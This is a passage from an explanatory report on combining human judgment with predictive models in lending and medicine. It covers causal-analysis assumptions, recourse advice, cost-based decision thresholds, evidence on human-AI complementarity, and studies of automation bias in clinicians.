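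The other assumption, overlap, requires that patients with the same controls differ in treatment. If every frail patient walks exactly two hours, T̃ is zero for all of them and they contribute nothing to the estimate. The software may still produce a figure for them by extending the pattern from healthier patients. Overlap often fails where an institution follows strict rules. A bank that never lends more than $5,000 to customers with low scores can't learn from its records how those customers would handle a $10,000 loan.

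Sameki and Nushi are therefore too optimistic when they write that the causal analysis prevents users from drawing conclusions from coincidental relationships. It does so only if the assumptions hold, and the dashboard produces its charts whether or not they do. Their example uses house prices, with fireplaces, garage space and overall finish quality among the treatments. For one house, room for one more car is estimated to add $39,596. A builder can add a garage, but larger garages tend to go with larger plots and wealthier streets. If the data describe these poorly, part of the $39,596 comes from the plot and neighbourhood rather than the garage.

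### Recommendations for diabetes patients

Microsoft's examples also include a notebook on providing "recommendations to patients using diabetes data". The data come from Efron and colleagues, who used them in 2004 to illustrate a statistical method. The dataset covers 442 patients and includes a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. *rai diabetes analysis*, a GitHub project, lists the ten inputs as age, sex, BMI, average blood pressure and six blood measurements.

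The ten inputs are age, sex, BMI, blood pressure and blood measurements. None of them records what a patient eats, does or takes, so the data can't answer the question about red meat that Sameki and Nushi used to introduce the causal panel. Anyone who wants a recommendation has to choose the treatments from these inputs. Age and sex are unsuitable, and a patient can't directly set any of the others.

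BMI is the most plausible input for a patient to change. A patient can lower it through diet, exercise, drugs or surgery, but it also falls when diabetes goes untreated. These routes have very different effects on health, so "the effect of a lower BMI" is an average over whatever made some of the 442 patients thinner than others. Controlling for the other inputs adds another problem. Excess weight does harm partly by raising blood pressure and blood sugar, so holding both constant removes part of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

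The blood measurements are worse candidates because several of them depend on each other. The data include total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the ratio of the two. Once total and HDL cholesterol are fixed, the ratio cannot vary, so there is no overlap. The same is largely true of LDL cholesterol, which laboratories commonly calculate from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides.

The units can also mislead. The dashboard's chart of average effects shows what happens when a treatment, such as BMI, rises by one unit. The widely used software library scikit-learn supplies these data by default in a rescaled form where one unit is about 21 standard deviations. For BMI that is roughly 93 points, which would take a patient from 26 to 119. A developer has to convert the figures back before a clinician can interpret them.

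A useful recommendation would need records of actions people took, such as starting a drug or joining an exercise programme, ideally from a randomised trial. Even with those records, a hospital could not have used the preview version to see how changing one patient's treatment would affect readmission. According to Microsoft, that feature worked only when the outcome was a quantity, such as disease progression, and readmission and loan default are yes-or-no outcomes.

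### What makes advice worth following

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing things within their control. According to research on the subject, advice has to change the prediction, be feasible, and take account of what else changes when the person acts. It should also still work when the person is assessed again.

Feasibility is the easiest to build in. Singh and colleagues describe a method by Ustun and colleagues that looks for the least demanding set of changes that would lead to approval, using only changes the applicant can make. In the earlier example, an applicant on a fixed pension would see only the suggestion about credit use. If no permitted change leads to approval, the method shows that too, and a loan officer could then tell the applicant not to waste time trying. But feasibility depends on the person, and the bank's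 data rarely show, for instance, which applicants can ask for longer hours.

Side effects are harder to account for, because a counterfactual explanation usually changes some inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Microsoft's researchers give the example of advice to get a higher degree without getting older. The loan demonstration has the same problem. Its inputs include income, the ratio of income to debt payments, and years in the current job. If income rises, so does the ratio, so the applicant may need a smaller raise than the dashboard shows. But many people raise their income by changing jobs, which resets their years in the current job to zero and could lead to a rejection. Karimi and colleagues, whose argument Singh and colleagues adopt, would search for the least demanding actions within a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. This is sound in principle, but someone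 has to supply the causal model, which rests on assumptions much like those behind the causal panel.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether people prefer explanations that give actions or target values. They trained a model on past loans and wrote 15 scenarios. In one, a customer with an income of $30,000 would have needed an income above $42,000 to be approved. Fifty-four online participants took the role of loan officer and ranked three explanations for each scenario. About 50% of first choices went to a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, 26% to a general one, such as reducing debt, and 24% to the target value alone. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and no applicant acted on them, so the study doesn't show that specific advice helps more people get a loan.

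The last demand, that advice should keep working, is largely outside the applicant's control. Microsoft promises that following a DiCE suggestion will lead to the desired result "as long as the model stays the same". But banks retrain their models, and saving money takes time. Suppose the applicant pays off $2,000, reaches 40% credit use, and returns a year later. If retraining has lowered the constant in the formula from −2 to −2.3, the score is now −0.3 and the model rejects the applicant again. Searching for the closest case makes such a rejection more likely, because the search tends to stop just past the threshold. Advice with a safety margin, say 34% instead of 40%, would still have led to approval after the update, but would have required paying off another $600.

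Advice can lead to changes in the model. Sharma and Kıcıman, in *Foundations of causal inference and its impacts on machine learning webinar*, point out that decisions based on a model alter the patterns it relies on. If many rejected applicants raise their card limits, low credit use stops being a good sign of repayment, and the next version of the model will probably give it less weight. Banks may also hesitate to give much advice for fear of revealing the model. The DiCE researchers found that a handful of counterfactual explanations can reproduce a model's behaviour around one case about as accurately as a method designed for that purpose.

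A bank could protect applicants by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes. The promise would cost the bank fairly little for applicants who paid off $2,000, because they are probably better risks than before. For those who only raised their credit limit, the bank might have to make loans that it would rightly refuse under the newer model. It could avoid most of that cost by telling applicants to reduce their debt, rather than the percentage of their credit limit that they use.

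## When do a person and a model together beat either alone?

A clinician or loan officer can improve on a model's recommendation by estimating the risk more accurately or by better judging the consequences of a mistake in the case at hand. The consequences come first here because they determine how much a better estimate would help.

### What the errors cost

Let p be the probability of the outcome in one case, F the cost of a false positive and N the cost of a false negative. A correct decision costs nothing. If a clinic acts as though the outcome will happen, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it acts as though the outcome won't happen, its expected cost is p × N. The two are equal at the threshold

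p* = F / (F + N)

and above that probability it is cheaper to act. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use the same rule in the form of odds: act when p / (1 − p) is greater than F / N.

Suppose a clinic is choosing whom to test for diabetes. It assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary test and 19 to a missed case, so it should test patients whose risk is above 1/20, or 5%. For a patient with a risk of 8%, the expected loss is 0.92 with testing and 1.52 without, so the clinic should test. At 3%, the figures are 0.97 and 0.57, so it shouldn't test. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, and here the clinic regards one missed case as being as bad as 19 unnecessary tests.

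A loan might earn the bank 1,000 if the borrower repays and lose it 5,000 if the borrower defaults. If the default risk is p, the bank's expected profit is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p, or 1,000 − 6,000p. This is zero at 16.7%, so the bank should approve only applicants below that risk. The formula gives the same threshold, because refusing a good borrower costs 1,000, approving a bad one costs 5,000, and 1,000/(1,000 + 5,000) is 16.7%.

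The formula can also be used to calculate the relative weight of the two errors from a threshold. The 27% threshold in the Philadelphia trial implies that one missed return to hospital is about 2.7 times as bad as one unneeded round of follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues used this approach to estimate the weights implicit in radiologists' recommendations. The median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, which corresponds to a threshold of about 33%.

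In health care, it is easy to overestimate what a hospital loses by not calling a patient, because the call might not have prevented a return to hospital. If a return costs 15,000, and follow-up costs 300 per patient and prevents one return in ten, follow-up saves an average of 1,500 for each patient who would otherwise return. It therefore pays for itself when a patient's risk of returning is above 300/1,500, or 20%. Someone who assumed that follow-up prevents every return would set the threshold at 2% and have nurses call almost everyone.

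A bank's management usually chooses these costs, or a developer does by leaving a default setting in place. Software commonly uses a 50% probability cutoff to choose between two classes, which treats both errors as equally bad. With that cutoff, the bank would approve an applicant with a 40% risk and lose 1,400 on average. The cutoff may also be why Microsoft's readmission model flagged so few patients.

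The bank's figures also leave out the applicant's losses. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant 1,000 as well, the threshold rises to 2,000/7,000, or 28.6%, and someone with a 20% risk of default gets the loan. But default harms borrowers too, so counting the applicant's interests can instead lower the threshold.

### What an interview can add

An applicant has an estimated risk of 20%. A loan would lose 200 on average, so the system recommends refusal. In an interview, the applicant shows the officer a signed contract for a permanent job, which the application form had no field for. Suppose that 30% of the applicants who would repay can show such a contract, but only 15% of those who would default. The contract then halves the odds of default:

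- odds before the interview: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds after it: 0.25 × ½ = 0.125
- risk after it: 0.125 / 1.125 = 11.1%

The expected result goes from −200 to +333, and the officer should approve.

If good and bad borrowers are equally likely to have such a contract, seeing one doesn't change the odds. The officer may feel more confident, but approval still loses 200 on average. The odds also stay the same if the model already uses the type of employment contract as an input, and an officer who adjusts them for the contract is counting it twice.

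The officer will find it hard to learn from experience whether their reasons for approving a loan are good. When the risk of default is 20%, four in five loans are repaid, so an officer who approves people for worthless reasons will still see most of them repay. To find out, the bank has to compare the default rate among many such approvals with 16.7%.

A dashboard that shows only the class doesn't show how far a new fact would have to lower the risk to reverse the decision. For an applicant at 60%, the same contract lowers the risk to 42.9%, and the bank would still lose about 1,570 on average if it made the loan. A fact that halves the odds can reverse a refusal only if the estimated risk is below 28.6%. An officer who sees only "refuse" can't tell an applicant at 20% from one at 60%, and may spend an hour reviewing the wrong one.

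### How good overrides have to be

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 900 right. A person reviews the cases and overrides the model in 60.

| | Errors corrected | Correct answers reversed | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| 60 overrides, well chosen | 40 | 20 | 920 (92%) |
| 60 overrides at random | 6 | 54 | 852 (85.2%) |

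Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. With this model, a random override is right one time in ten, so the person has to be much better than chance at finding errors just to avoid lowering accuracy.

Improving on a model's accuracy gets harder as the model gets better. The person in the second row caught 40% of the errors and wrongly reversed about 2% of the correct answers. With a model that is 98% accurate, someone with the same rates would correct 8 errors in 1,000 cases but wrongly reverse about 22 correct answers, so accuracy would fall to 96.6%.

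The 50% rule also assumes that both errors cost the same. When a loan officer changes a refusal to an approval, the bank gains 1,000 if the borrower repays and loses 5,000 if not, so at least five in six of these borrowers must repay for the bank to break even. Changing approvals to refusals breaks even if only one in six of those applicants would have defaulted. The bank can check only the first kind of override, because applicants it refuses have no repayment record on the loan.

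Some of the model's 100 errors may also be impossible to catch, because even a well-calibrated model estimates a low risk for some patients who return. A clinician can't correct such an error without knowing something that distinguishes the patient from others with the same estimate.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing expert judgment with formulas long before machine learning. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons and found that clinicians almost never did better than a simple statistical rule. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, experts were substantially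 better in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest.

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A formula may predict quite accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard it. The broken leg is rare, easy to verify, almost decisive and missing from the data. The severance payment that the German bank adviser described to Züger and colleagues nearly meets these conditions. Most of what a loan officer learns in an interview is much weaker evidence.

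Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when interview data were available. This weakens the defense of human decisions that relies on soft information. The likely reason is that people get many impressions and a few useful facts from an interview and can't easily separate the two.

These studies mostly compared a person alone with a formula alone. They support the view that a formula should replace an expert who has nothing to add, but a hospital can't use them to predict what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer before deciding.

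### People and models together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. To combine different kinds of scores, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

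On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In decision tasks, this shortfall was 0.27. There was therefore no complementarity on average, meaning that the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

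| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so someone who always knew which answer to believe would reach those figures. People came close on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to always accept the AI's answer.

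A person and a model together can beat either alone only when they tend to make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. If they are wrong in all the same cases, the second opinion adds nothing, however accurate it is.

A hospital or bank that can't automate for legal reasons mainly cares about the gain over people working alone, which was substantial, so the results are more encouraging for it than the headline figure suggests. Many of the participants were online workers or students doing unfamiliar tasks, without the private information that a clinician or loan officer may have. The results varied so much between experiments that an average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The AI in these studies is now old, but newer models are more likely to be better than the person, which is the situation where the combination did worst.

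### Radiologists with a model and a patient history

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether experts who do have private information use it well. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. In random order, the radiologists saw some images alone, some with a model's risk estimates, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The model used only the image. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

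The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and combining its estimates with the radiologists' own in the statistically best way would have raised this to 0.88. When the radiologists saw the model's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average they were no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the experts' opinion by 4%.

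The average was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists improved when the model gave a very low probability of disease. They got worse when its estimate was in the middle range, and when they had been confident, without the model, that the patient did not have the disease.

If someone combined evidence perfectly, seeing more information would not make them do worse, on average, on any group of cases. Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses by two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, a form of algorithm aversion. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the weight was 0.26 for the evidence from the AI and 0.88 for their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks the risk is 20%, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The correct answer is 50%, but with those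 weights the radiologist ends up at about 30%.

This mistake alone would only make the model less helpful. The radiologists' other mistake, which made their assessments worse, was to treat the model's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and the model estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it. Taken alone, that is evidence for the disease. But if the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow and would expect the model to give 60% for such an image, an estimate of 30% is a reason for doubt. A radiologist who overlooks this raises their own estimate when they should lower it. The researchers calculated that the two ways of reading the evidence pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of the assessments.

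A loan officer can make the same mistake with a credit score. An officer who has read that an applicant missed two payments may naturally take a moderately bad score as confirmation that the applicant is risky, even though the score may be better than expected for someone with that history.

The experiment has limits. It used the experts' combined opinion as the correct answer, and that opinion can be wrong about the patient, although the main results held up when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways. The radiologists read past cases and had only brief training with the model. With its help, 48% of them did improve. The model dates from 2019 and could not read the clinical history. A newer system that can read it would have some of the information that only the radiologists had.

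### The person also has to look

A person with valuable knowledge adds nothing unless they examine the case. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes this as a matter of incentives. In the paper's formal model, a worker can either check a case properly, at a cost C, or accept the AI's answer. Checking makes sense only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

Suppose C is 0.1 and a proper check always finds the right answer. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the worker checks every case and gets everything right. If the AI improves to 92%, the worker stops checking and accuracy falls to 92%. This is rational for the worker, because a check would now raise the chance of a right answer by only 0.08, which is less than C. A bank might still want its loan officers to check, because the bank loses money on bad loans while the officers do the extra work.

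Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés each, with AI recommendations of varying quality or with none. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The task was narrow, since the recruiters judged only the candidates' mathematical ability, and a bank would have little reason to choose a worse model deliberately. But the result does show that a bank can't infer how accurate a person and a model will be together from the model's accuracy alone.

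Experience isn't a reliable safeguard in medicine either. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than others, although the studies disagreed. Separate experiments have examined whether people follow wrong advice.

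### When the model is far ahead

The newest AI systems have outscored physicians on some diagnostic tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents ask questions, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

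All the cases were simulated, so the system did not have to get a clear account of the symptoms from a frightened or confused patient. The journal's cases are also unusually hard, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the comparison left out the specialists and medical teams who would normally handle them. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the system also had a large lead on those.

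Most of the ability of Microsoft's system came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases, and the system added about four percentage points while cutting the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case. With the newer GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia, but it did not improve on the emergency cases.

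These figures compare doctors with the system, but don't show what a doctor would achieve with its help. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found applies here, a generalist with the system would do much better than a generalist alone and somewhat worse than the system. In Microsoft's next test, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, consenting patients will receive the system's recommendations alongside normal care, and those recommendations will be compared with the doctors' decisions. The test will show whether the system still outperforms doctors when the patients are real, but it again compares the two separately.

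Diagnosis also differs from the decisions in this report because the patient already has the condition, and it can usually be identified even in difficult cases. But whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so even a much better model may improve the estimate only a little.

### The case for automating

The case for letting the model decide is strongest where it is clearly more accurate than its human reviewers. Each override is then more likely to do harm than good unless the reviewer has unusual information, and decades of research suggest that experts think they have such information far more often than they do. A model also gives the same answer for the same file every time, while the radiologists' accuracy varied widely and patients don't choose who reads their X-ray. A radiologist in the experiment also cost about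 $10 per patient, which a hospital could spend on patients who need a doctor for other reasons.

Better displays may not help a person and a model perform better together. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between experiments that gave people explanations or confidence levels and experiments that didn't. An institution that keeps a person in the decision only because it seems safer may be making its decisions less accurate.

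One objection is that this argument depends on having a good model. Readmission models such as DERRI are poor at ranking new patients by risk, so a clinician who knows that a patient can't afford insulin may be able to improve a lot on the model's prediction. A hospital can't assume that either the clinician's or the model's estimates are better, so it has to compare them on its own patients.

Another argument against full automation is that a lender that automates every refusal never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, so its claim that the model is 90% accurate may apply only to the people it approved. Officers who override refusals provide some of the missing outcomes. But an automated lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, because officers pick applicants who seem promising. At a 20% risk, each such loan costs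 the bank 200 on average.

The hardest objection for automation to answer is that the harm from a wrong decision varies between patients. The 5% threshold for diabetes testing assumes that a missed case is as bad as 19 unnecessary tests. For a frail patient of 88 who would gain little from early treatment, a missed case might be only as bad as 6 unnecessary tests, which raises the threshold to 14.3%. A clinician who decides not to test this patient at a risk of 8% may fully accept the model's estimate and be correcting only the threshold. A count of right and wrong predictions would not show this reason for the override. In principle, software could ask each patient how they weigh these harms, but someone has to discuss them with the patient first. The objection is weaker in lending, because the bank's gains and losses are much the same from one applicant to the next.

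### Giving whole cases to one or the other

A model can handle some cases and leave the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the model's estimate should check each X-ray for a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the model should read almost all the X-rays. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the model's estimate. Compared with having unassisted radiologists read every X-ray, the most accurate division of cases would reduce errors and save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

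The conclusion depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the model's help. The researchers also considered only one condition at a time, and radiologists might behave differently once they knew they were getting only the hard cases. There is little direct evidence on such arrangements. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

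The yellow light in the German banks already works partly like this. The loan example shows how a bank could set the limits of the yellow zone. If an officer always asks for the job contract and interprets it correctly, the interview has the following average value before its own cost:

| Risk estimate | Decision without an interview | Average gain from an interview |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | approve | 0 |
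| 15% | approve | 43 |
| 16.7% | either | 125 |
| 20% | refuse | 90 |
| 25% | refuse | 38 |
| 30% | refuse | 0 |

For applicants below the risk threshold, whom the system would approve, an interview helps by letting the bank refuse those who turn out not to have a contract. If an interview costs 50, the bank should interview applicants with a risk between about 15% and 24% and let the system decide the rest. Stronger evidence from the officer would justify a wider range, as would broken-leg cases, in which the officer knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. Because these cases can occur at any risk, applicants outside the range also need a way to ask for a review. If the risk estimates are badly calibrated, officers will interview the wrong people.

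## How often do people follow a model that is wrong?

A badly calibrated model gives bad advice even on cases that people review, and their review helps only if they notice that the advice is wrong. Published estimates of how often people follow wrong advice range from a few percent of cases to well over half, largely because researchers count different things.

### Counting the errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when a loan officer refuses a good applicant because of a red light. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Mosier and colleagues, which includes both.

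Suppose that clinicians judge 200 cases twice, first alone and then with a model's advice. Each time they decide whether a patient needs extra follow-up, and the researchers know the right answer. The clinicians change their minds only to agree with the model. The invented results are:

| | Cases | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 160 | 112 | 136 |
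| Model flags a patient who needs no follow-up | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Model does not flag a patient who needs it | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 157 |

The wrong flags led to four errors of commission, and the missing flags led to three errors of omission. Researchers call it a negative consultation when someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. The seven negative consultations are 3.5% of all cases, 17.5% of the 40 cases with wrong advice, and 25% of the 28 cases in which the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong. The last figure best measures how easily the model misleads people, because wrong advice could change a right answer to a wrong one only in those 28 cases. Many papers report the share of all cases, which also depends on how often the model is wrong.

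After seeing the advice, the clinicians agreed with the model's wrong answer in 19 of the 40 cases. In 12 of these, they had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice, so the other seven errors came from the model. A hospital that records only final decisions couldn't tell those seven from the other 12.

Switching to a model's wrong answer can be reasonable. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a clinician is right in 70%, and their errors are independent, then only the model is right in 27% of cases and only the clinician in 7%. When they disagree, the model is right about four times in five. A clinician with nothing else to go on should follow it, and will then repeat all its mistakes. Following wrong advice is automation bias only if the clinician overlooked or gave too little weight to evidence that the advice was wrong.

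Some of the effect may also not be specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* summarises three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that used numeric predictions about teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, and civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

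### Results from before 2025

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) found 74 papers that met its criteria among 13,821 searched, from health care, aviation and other fields. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) pooled four of the health-care studies. In three, participants read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders.

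When the computer gave wrong advice, people who used it made the same error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The 54% alone would overstate how often people followed the computer, because people without it made these errors more than three-quarters as often.

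Four other studies found negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases. The tools could still help overall. In one study, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers changed for the worse.

These studies provide little evidence about omissions. In an aviation study that Goddard cites, 55% of responses were errors of omission and none were errors of commission, while two other studies found more errors of commission. Asking people for an answer before they see the advice may also hide omissions, because it makes them look at every case, whereas staff at a busy hospital might not open the file of a patient the model hasn't flagged.

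In the randomized study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

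The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but a clinic with a better system shouldn't expect losses on that scale, because nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

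### Trials since 2025

The most direct recent test of advice from a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases.

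About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in gave an average score of 84.9% to those with the original advice and 73.3% to those with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

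The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate two effects within the 14-point difference. Wrong advice may have misled some physicians, but the group with errors also got less correct help. A physician who ignored every flawed suggestion could still have scored lower than one who received good suggestions for all six cases. Sánchez also points out that every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether training reduces the problem. Qazi and colleagues have since tested reminders and similar nudges as a remedy.

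In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 changed from right to wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, and 29 changed from wrong to right when its advice was right.

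Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, based on 38 changes in 560 cases. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with AI, because experts often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often. On average, the estimates were about two percentage points closer to the truth with AI, but more of them moved to the wrong side of the 25% line because of its advice than moved to the right side.

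In a test of AI omissions that Sánchez reviews, Taib and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors. Still, the drop is large for experienced readers whose job is to find cancers, and they saw no wrong advice on the screen that might have made them suspicious.

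*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each of 21 cases. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Nobody judged the cases without AI, so some participants may have accepted wrong recommendations because they would have made the same mistakes on their own. But participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, which suggests that many had doubts and accepted them anyway.

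### Why people follow wrong advice

One likely reason people follow a wrong model is that checking a good model seems like a waste of time. If a model is right in 98% of cases and a proper check takes five minutes, a clinician who checks every case spends more than four hours for each error found. Dell'Acqua's recruiters checked less when they had the better AI, much as this arithmetic would predict. Goddard likewise cites studies in which people monitored a highly reliable system less closely than a less reliable one.

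The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A dashboard that lets users accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for an override likewise makes correcting an error more work than accepting it.

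The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts moved about 54% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's with the countdown, and 48% without it. There were 19 negative consultations in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, the difference may be partly due to chance. Other experiments they cite found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

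Workload is thought to have a similar effect because it leaves less attention for checking. Goddard found some support for this, but also a study in which harder cases made people inspect the data more closely and perform better. Many routine files may therefore be more dangerous than a few difficult ones.

People who doubt their own judgment have more reason to defer. Goddard cites an experiment in which physicians accepted advice more often when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. The pathology experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident before the advice, though the effect of confidence was small. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. That could mean that confident people defer more, or that agreeing with the system made them feel confident.

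Fear of blame is a plausible reason for following a wrong model, but it is harder to test with written cases, where nobody loses a job or faces a lawsuit. A loan officer who overrides the system's refusal can be blamed if the borrower defaults, whereas one who follows its approval can blame the system. Sánchez notes that a physician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Goddard found two studies in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias and a third in which it had no effect, although people in the third study who felt accountable anyway made fewer errors.

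### Rejecting advice that is right

The table of 200 cases also contains possible examples of algorithm aversion. The model was right in 48 cases that the clinicians had got wrong, and the clinicians kept their own answer in 24 of them. These 24 lost opportunities outnumber the seven negative consultations. Training staff only to be suspicious of the model might prevent some negative consultations but lead to more lost opportunities.

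For numeric advice, researchers often measure how far people move towards it. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight of advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

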